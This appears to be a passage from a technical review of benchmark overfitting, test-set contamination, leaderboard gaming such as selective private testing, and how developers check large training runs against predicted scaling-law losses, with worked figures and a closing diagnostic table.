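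Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, the program computes it on both the training and held-out data. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which the analyst already knows. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The analyst can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the noise experiment, the program's answers stayed close to the truth, with errors of up to 4 points.

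The Ladder is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a best score of 70.0% and a margin of 1 point, a submission that scores 70.4% leaves the board at 70.0%, so the participant can't exploit the small difference. For k submissions and a test set of n examples, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of (log k) / n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that error by about 1.3, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack can grow tenfold. Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings nearly matched Kaggle's own. The competition had little overfitting, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

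The Ladder is a leaderboard method that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Researchers may already behave similarly if they react only to clear improvements. This would help explain why a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions found little serious overfitting.

The explanation is weaker for language models, because their leaderboards report many scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that this gives submissions far more chances to be the best on some measure, and each new best reveals a little more about the hidden questions. They attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with programs that send each question to one of two models at random, then combined the most successful programs. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the average score, 49% of the attacks produced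 a submission that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When it revealed the task scores of each submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, 95% did. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the scores followed the line

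new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both in percent. Models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead grew slightly.

A drop like this could come from selection on the old test set, a difference between the old and new images, or random sampling. With 10,000 new images, sampling error was at most about 1 point. If selection were the cause, later models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from more tuning on the old images, but they lost the least. The size of the drop also counts against simple selection. ImageNet's old test set had 50,000 images, so even picking the best of a million independent, equally good models would inflate a 75% score by less than 1 point.

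There is also direct evidence that small differences in the images affect accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers which candidate images showed a given object, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool according to how many workers had picked each image. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match it most closely, 3.2 points lower on the second, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers picked most often. The labels were correct in all three sets, but the classifiers did much worse on slightly less obvious pictures.

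The study can't rule out every kind of overfitting. If selection had inflated every model's score by the same number of points, their ranking would be the same. Testing for that would require new images from exactly the same distribution, and nobody had set any aside.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

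To measure this effect, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so chance would produce a gap that size about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as users cast new votes on the published model. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an equal opponent. LMArena also objects that a simulation by Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary spread between versions. This seems right, since their paper gives a gain of about 100 points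 for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. But LMArena's other reply, that the two copies' uncertainty ranges overlap, doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the best of several scores inflates the result when the differences are noise. The new votes are the real safeguard. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

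The two sides also disagree about training on the leaderboard's data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of data and raised the share that came from Chatbot Arena from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model, not people, judges the answers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

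### Finding test questions in the training data

Developers who have the training corpus can search it for the benchmark's text, much as they search for copies shared by training and validation sets. *K2-Horizon* looked for sequences of 8 tokens that also occur in a benchmark question, extended each match as far as it went, and removed documents with a high enough overlap. It found little contamination, but notes that the method misses paraphrased or translated questions. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small model for robots and other devices, also searched the model's fine-tuning data by meaning, using numerical representations of sentences. This finds rewordings, but someone then has to decide whether two similar questions are really the same.

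Outsiders usually can't search the corpus, so they change the questions instead. If a model does much worse on a reworded question, it may have memorized the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies three methods to MMLU, which covers 57 subjects:

| Method | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for copies of the text | 513 | 13.8% contaminated |
| Reword the question | 100 | Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points |
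| Ask the model to fill in hidden parts of the question | 513 | 72.5% flagged, averaged over six models |

The first and last rows differ so much that they can hardly be measuring the same thing. A model that knows the subject can often guess a missing part of a question without having trained on it. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the questions but none exactly, which is as consistent with good guessing as with memory. The highest contamination rate for a single subject, 66.7% in philosophy, also means little, because 513 questions across 57 subjects is about nine per subject on average.

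Rewording a question is an imperfect check, because the new version may be harder. It can also miss contamination, since a model that has learned the answer may still give it when the question is worded differently.

Writing entirely new questions of the same kind avoids the second problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. *YourBench* (2025) describes a program that writes new questions from source documents. Its developers used it to imitate seven MMLU subjects. The new questions were harder, but eight models ranked in the same order by average score on both sets. Agreement on individual subjects was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38 across the 56 pairs of model and subject.

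Another approach is to test only on material published after the model's training ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes a benchmark that regularly collects new text and measures how well base models predict it. But a recently published page may quote much older text. The test set also has to keep changing, since later models may train on it.

### Models that recite the test

The clearest evidence that a test set has leaked is a model reproducing test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open base models a few solved examples and one question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let the models keep writing past the answer. It counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

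ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96.3% of HumanEval (a set of programming problems), 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. In one case it reproduced four HumanEval problems in their original order, including a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over the 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval recited | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
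|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The correction drops ERNIE from first place to last. But it is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair estimate of its programming ability. ERNIE's true average presumably lies between its original and corrected averages, so the test shows that its first place is unreliable but not where it should rank.

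The method can also miss a lot of leakage. HumanEval+ extends HumanEval and keeps the same problems, but ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of it, probably because the reference solutions differ. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test problems. The method also gives false alarms. All four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other.

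The same study examined programming agents, which work through a task in several steps. Another team had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. It is hard to tell how much of this came from overfitting and how much from harder tasks without a model that had certainly never trained on similar tasks. A check for hidden rules gave more specific evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included a grading rule that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention none.

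Contamination can give a model a top score without the ability the test is meant to measure. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained small, old-fashioned language models on public test sets. One of them beat the best published score on nine of ten tests in a well-known collection, including MMLU, where it scored 93.8% against the previous best of 80.9%.

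### Withdrawn benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix. OpenAI, which created it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some bugs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one bug when given only its identification number.

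The other reason is faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Many of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, for example because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. Contamination is especially helpful on such tasks, since a model that has memorized the original fix can also meet the unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The evidence shows that contamination happened, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to the scores.

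OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken because of faulty tests and task descriptions, not contamination. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as solved, perhaps because some had tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

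### Do rankings survive?

People often argue that inflated scores don't matter much if the best model still comes first. The evidence that rankings hold is fairly good when all the models face the same pressure. They held on the new ImageNet test set, in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, and in the average scores on *YourBench*. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing benchmark questions changed language models' scores but largely preserved their order.

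Inflated scores can still rank models correctly, unless some models gain much more than others. If model A would truly score 70% and model B 72%, adding 4 points to both leaves B ahead, but adding 10 points to A alone puts A well in front. Tuning on a shared test set is closer to the first case, because most developers do it and it adds only a few points. Contamination is closer to the second, as the benchmarks that models recited show. The studies in which rankings held mostly compared models across a wide range of ability, and models close in ability are much harder to rank. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighboring agents among the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

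A ranking can also be correct for one test but be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models' rankings on common-sense benchmarks typically differed by six or seven places from their rankings on other language tasks.

Some decisions still depend on the absolute score. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to track whether its models are approaching capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Knowing that a new model is better than the last one isn't enough to decide this, and a score affected by both memorized fixes and faulty tests could be too high or too low.

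## How do developers decide whether to trust a run they cannot repeat?

Developers of the largest models choose a recipe using small runs, predict the loss the big run should reach, and accept the big run if its final loss is close to the prediction. Published predictions have mostly been within 1% of the actual loss. A close match is strong evidence that training went as planned, though developers can infer little from it about how the model will behave.

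Computing time explains why developers repeat some runs and not others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team trained the base model once, which took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Each fine-tuning run took a day or two, so the team could try four learning rates side by side and keep the best.

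### Choosing the recipe

Developers have to use small runs to settle everything they can't try at full size. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and its largest small-scale experiments trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as they run, offers a more detailed example. Its biggest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the formula that set one of its learning rates:

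learning rate = 0.0876 × tokens^(−0.346) × width^(−0.345) × √(tokens per batch)

With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per batch, this gives about 7.6 × 10^−4. Doubling the length of the run would lower it by about 21%.

The team chose the training data in a similar way. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes sorting documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then did just over 1,000 small runs, each with a different mixture, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each group's share. That is only about five runs per group, so the small runs probably make the recommended mixture look somewhat better than it is.

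### Predicted loss as an acceptance test

For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning of a model that large isn't feasible, so OpenAI worked on making training predictable across sizes. The law was

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is the training compute and c is the loss floor. OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, which was not in the training set. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

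Marin publishes its predictions before training starts, which prevents a team from quietly dropping the ones that fail. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and the final loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result was within 1% of the prediction, which puts the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

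| Run | Basis of the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Runs with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute | "High accuracy", with no percentage |
| Marin's Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 300 times less compute, published in advance | Within 0.2% |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters | Published in advance | Within 1% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, 2.8 trillion parameters | Smaller runs and the first 3 of the run's own 95 checkpoints | Within 0.3% |

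The Delphi result comes from Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one of the smaller models in that series. The Microsoft result, from *Universal scaling law* (2026), is a weaker test than the two advance predictions because the researchers already had the whole curve and used three points from it.

As in the experiments with repeated documents, a small excess in loss can mean a lot of wasted compute. Microsoft's own law for its models is

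L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

At 10^24 operations, the curve gives a loss of 0.885. By the same calculation as before, a run that ended 1% above that would have wasted about 23% of its compute, and one that ended 0.2% above it about 5%. A developer who accepts any run within 1% of the curve could miss a fault that wasted a fifth of the compute.

A loss well below the prediction also needs an explanation. The recipe may have worked better at scale, validation text may have leaked into the training data, or the new corpus may contain more text that is easy to predict.

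A more basic weakness of the test is that it compares the big run only with small runs that used the same recipe. If they all trained on the same junk data, or with the same bug, their losses can still lie on a smooth curve and the big run can land exactly on it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a possible fault of this kind in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. Outside researchers reran part of its training from the public files and found that the configuration set the strength of one penalty to 10^−5, but the training program never passed that value on and used its default of 10^−4. The mistake may have been harmless, but every run with that program and setting would have shared it.

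### Watching the loss

*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's 2025 talk about training that model, reports that much of the work after a run begins is watching loss curves. About half the time, something that looks very bad turns out to be fine, and the speaker took this false alarm rate as a sign that the team was looking closely enough. OpenAI built tools to tell whether a problem came from faulty hardware, corrupted data or a bug in the code. One crash occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to ignore, but the team kept looking for the cause.

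A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, usually after an unusually large update. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but Marin's retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model describes some that lasted longer. The recipe had been stable with 8 billion parameters and in trial runs with 70 billion, but this model had frequent spikes from early on. The team asked other developers whether to worry, and their answers ranged from calling the spikes acceptable to calling the run doomed.

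The team first limited the size of the gradient more strictly, then limited the size of each update, and later skipped steps whose updates were far larger than recent ones. These measures made the spikes milder at best, and by step 80,000 they had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped for a few thousand steps. The team also switched to a different optimizer, but the loss eventually climbed.

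The team stopped the loss spikes by changing the model itself. They added a step that normalizes the numbers each attention layer compares, which keeps them from growing too large. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, a small amount next to the 2.7 trillion already used. The team had known about this fix beforehand but left it out because the smaller model hadn't needed it.

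The spike in Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model, mentioned earlier, was a similar surprise, because the team had not seen it in smaller models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the team found a remedy by testing fixes on a model with fewer layers but the same width, which reproduced the failure and took much less compute. A small test model can therefore miss an instability because it is too narrow, so it may be better to save compute by removing layers than by reducing width. OpenAI took a more compute-intensive precaution and did several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5.

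Comparing training loss with validation loss helps to locate a problem. Near step 190,000 of the final phase of Marin's 32B run, training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while validation loss didn't move. The model had therefore not changed much, so the data must have. The team traced the shift to the way its program shuffled the corpus. For the x-th example, the program took the one at position

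(a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of examples. This visits each example once, but if a is small, say 3, neighboring draws come from neighboring positions. If similar documents sit together in the corpus, the model then trains on long runs of similar text. With a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics text, the team repeated the final phase from step 160,000. Validation losses improved across the board, though the change of text may account for some of that.

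Deliberately changing the data also shifts training loss. Dial's chart of the 535-billion-parameter run marks two changes to the data mixture and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once. Loss on a fixed set of outside text is easier to compare across such changes, and Marin's forecast uses this kind of measure. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) records a public prediction of the final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text.

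### Private code, benchmarks and trial fine-tuning

A validation loss is misleading if the model has memorized the validation text. To avoid this, OpenAI measures loss on its internal codebase, which it knows is not public. A speaker in the company's talk called it the best held-out set OpenAI had. But it covers only code, and the earlier comparison of losses on web text and code showed that a model can be better at code and worse at ordinary prose. Outsiders also can't check the result.

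Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but they are often too hard for small models. The Olmo team therefore built an easier set for its small experiments, scored by the bits per byte that a model needs to predict the correct answer. The team collected about 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and grouped the benchmarks that ranked those models similarly. It removed noisy benchmarks or added questions to them.

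The team also set aside four benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 until release. On the mathematics tests that guided development, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0. On the held-back mathematics test, it scored 29.6 and Llama scored 40.3. In programming, Olmo 3 scored higher than Llama on both the development tests (39.7 to 36.3) and the held-back test (21.8 to 11.8). The mathematics result could mean that the team had tuned its choices to particular tests, but the held-back test may just require different skills.

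Contamination usually raises a score, but in Marin's 32B run it lowered one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an early version of the final model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The training data contained test questions in a different format from the benchmark's. The model had learned that format and assigned a low probability to the usual one. The score rose from 54.7% to 69.1% in the repeated final phase, which left out those questions. An unexpectedly low score is therefore also a reason to search the training data.

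The last check is to fine-tune a base model briefly and test the result, which can reveal damage from catastrophic overtraining before a developer commits to a checkpoint. Yandex gave every base model it compared the same fine-tuning on examples of multi-step tasks, then tested it on tasks of that kind. Full reinforcement learning raised the scores further, but important differences were already visible after this shorter training. The Olmo team likewise judged candidate data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to fine-tuning. Diagnostics that use only the weights, such as correlation traps, have not been tested enough at this scale to replace any of these checks.

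### What outsiders can see

Marin publishes the most, including its training and validation losses and its forecasts. The Olmo 3 report plots the loss of both base models. The team also released the training logs and every checkpoint, so anyone with enough computing power can measure the loss on text they choose. Microsoft published the fitted law for its model and a validation curve that covers about the last 80% of the compute. Yandex reported how well different validation losses ranked its models and plotted training loss, but its comparisons with other companies' models rely on benchmark scores.

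OpenAI disclosed less than Marin. The GPT-4 report shows the final loss only on private code, which outsiders can't compare with anything, and the quotes from the GPT-4.5 talk include no loss figures. Readers can check whether Marin's run met its forecast, but they have to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4's did.

### How far to rely on scale

The main argument for trusting the method is its record. Developers published margins for three of the four forecasts above, ranging from 0.2% to 1%. Where they gave a compute ratio, the forecasts extrapolated to 130 to 300 times the compute. Developers also have reason to trust a run that uses most of its text once, because it is unlikely to overfit. Even a run that repeats its text can be predictable if the small runs repeat theirs to the same extent. Microsoft's small runs did, which is probably one reason its forecast held.

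Most of the runs on record went well, though. GPT-4's prediction was for a "properly-trained" model, which does not describe the early stages of Marin's 32B run or Yandex's first attempt. A scaling law fitted to stable small runs cannot predict that a larger run will become unstable.

Developers also rarely repeat runs, so they seldom know how much the final loss would vary by chance. Marin is an exception because it trained Delphi models with different random seeds at up to 10^23 operations. Its 535-billion-parameter run used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about 25 times as many, and repeating it would have doubled the cost.

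Error bars calculated from small runs are a poor substitute for repeating the large one. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* tested ordinary 95% intervals in a simulation and found that, beyond the range of the fitted runs, they were all correct at once only 61% of the time. Some of that shortfall may come from requiring several intervals to be correct together, since even three perfect, independent 95% intervals would all be correct only 86% of the time. The paper proposes setting some runs aside, measuring how far the scaling law's predictions miss them, and using those misses to set the width of the interval. Such methods generally assume that the runs set aside resemble the one being predicted, which is in doubt when that run is much larger.

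Yandex also found that an improvement in a short run can vanish in a long one. To teach its models more facts, the team added rewritten versions of encyclopedia pages and questions about them. In short runs that continued training an existing model, models trained on repeated text, questions and rewrites scored 6.9 points higher on a test of facts than models trained on repeated text alone. The expected gains did not appear in much longer runs with a larger corpus, and some of these runs did worse than the short ones. The team attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text. Rewriting far more pages brought back some of the gain.

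This problem would not have shown up in the final loss, because facts make up a tiny share of the tokens. Developers who rely on small runs should therefore repeat the most important comparisons at a few increasing lengths and be suspicious of any gain that shrinks as the runs get longer.

### Equal loss, different behavior

Models with the same low held-out loss can behave differently on other inputs. Many different parameter settings can predict the validation text equally well, and chance factors such as the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one a run ends up with. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and found that accuracy was about the same on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on distorted ones. BERT, an early language model, showed similar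 variation on tests of gender stereotypes.

Evidence from newer language models is more scattered but supports the same conclusion. As earlier sections described, fine-tuning can damage models with equal pretraining loss to very different degrees, and the order of the fine-tuning passages can change which token a hyperfitted model ranks first.

For the short stage after pretraining, the OLMo 2 team trained with several data orders, then picked the best result for its 1-billion-parameter model and merged several for the larger ones. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed social bias in these models through every stage, but used only one data order for each model. It therefore can't show how much bias varies between runs that differ only in data order, though someone could measure this using the public checkpoints.

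An average can also hide differences between kinds of text. Suppose 90% of a validation set is American English and 10% is another variety. One model has a loss of 1.9 on the first and 2.9 on the second, and another has 2.0 on both. Both average 2.0, but the first is much worse for a tenth of the text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to track such gaps. If the loss on each kind of text follows a power law, a × C^(−α) for one and b × C^(−β) for the other, then

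second loss / first loss = (b/a) × C^(α−β)

The ratio b/a is the initial gap, and α − β determines whether it widens or closes with more compute. If α is larger than β, the second group falls further behind even as its loss improves. The researchers trained 255 models to study this and applied the method to regional varieties of English and questions about risky AI behavior.

Neither the validation loss nor its match with the predicted curve can reveal bad behavior that is rare enough. Suppose a model behaves badly after a phrase that occurs once in every million tokens, and that this adds 5 nats to the loss at that point. The average loss rises by 0.000005 nats. Marin's most accurate forecast had an error of 0.2%, which on a loss of 2.25 is 0.0045 nats, or 900 times that rise.

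Fine-tuning then changes the model's behavior again, so developers need to test the version that people will use. Passing those tests is evidence about that particular model, so a second model trained with the same recipe needs its own tests even if it reaches the same loss.

### Common patterns and what to check next

| Pattern | Likely readings | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises, accuracy rises | Growing overconfidence | Fit a temperature at each checkpoint and see whether the scaled loss still falls |
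| Validation loss rises, accuracy falls | Overfitting or wrong labels | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, then try fewer epochs or more weight decay |
| Pretraining loss falls, fine-tuned score falls | Catastrophic overtraining, or a fine-tuning learning rate that is too high | Fine-tune several checkpoints the same way, at more than one learning rate |
| Training loss shifts, validation loss doesn't | Change in the data or a bad shuffle | Look at the loss for each source and the order of the batches |
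| Both losses spike | Unstable training or a hardware fault | Inspect gradients and updates, then try to reproduce the spike in a model with fewer layers and the same width |
| Both losses fall smoothly but stay above the predicted curve | Bad learning rate, a bug, or a poor extrapolation | Rerun a small model with the current code and compare it with its old result |
| Final loss is well below the prediction | Leaked validation text, easier data, or a recipe that scales better than expected | Measure the loss on private text and search for copies |
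| Loss is as predicted, one benchmark is oddly low | Contamination in another format, or a problem with the prompt | Change the prompt format and search the corpus for the questions |
| Loss and benchmarks are as predicted, but the model behaves badly in use | Underspecification, or an effect of fine-tuning | Test the behavior directly, before and after fine-tuning |
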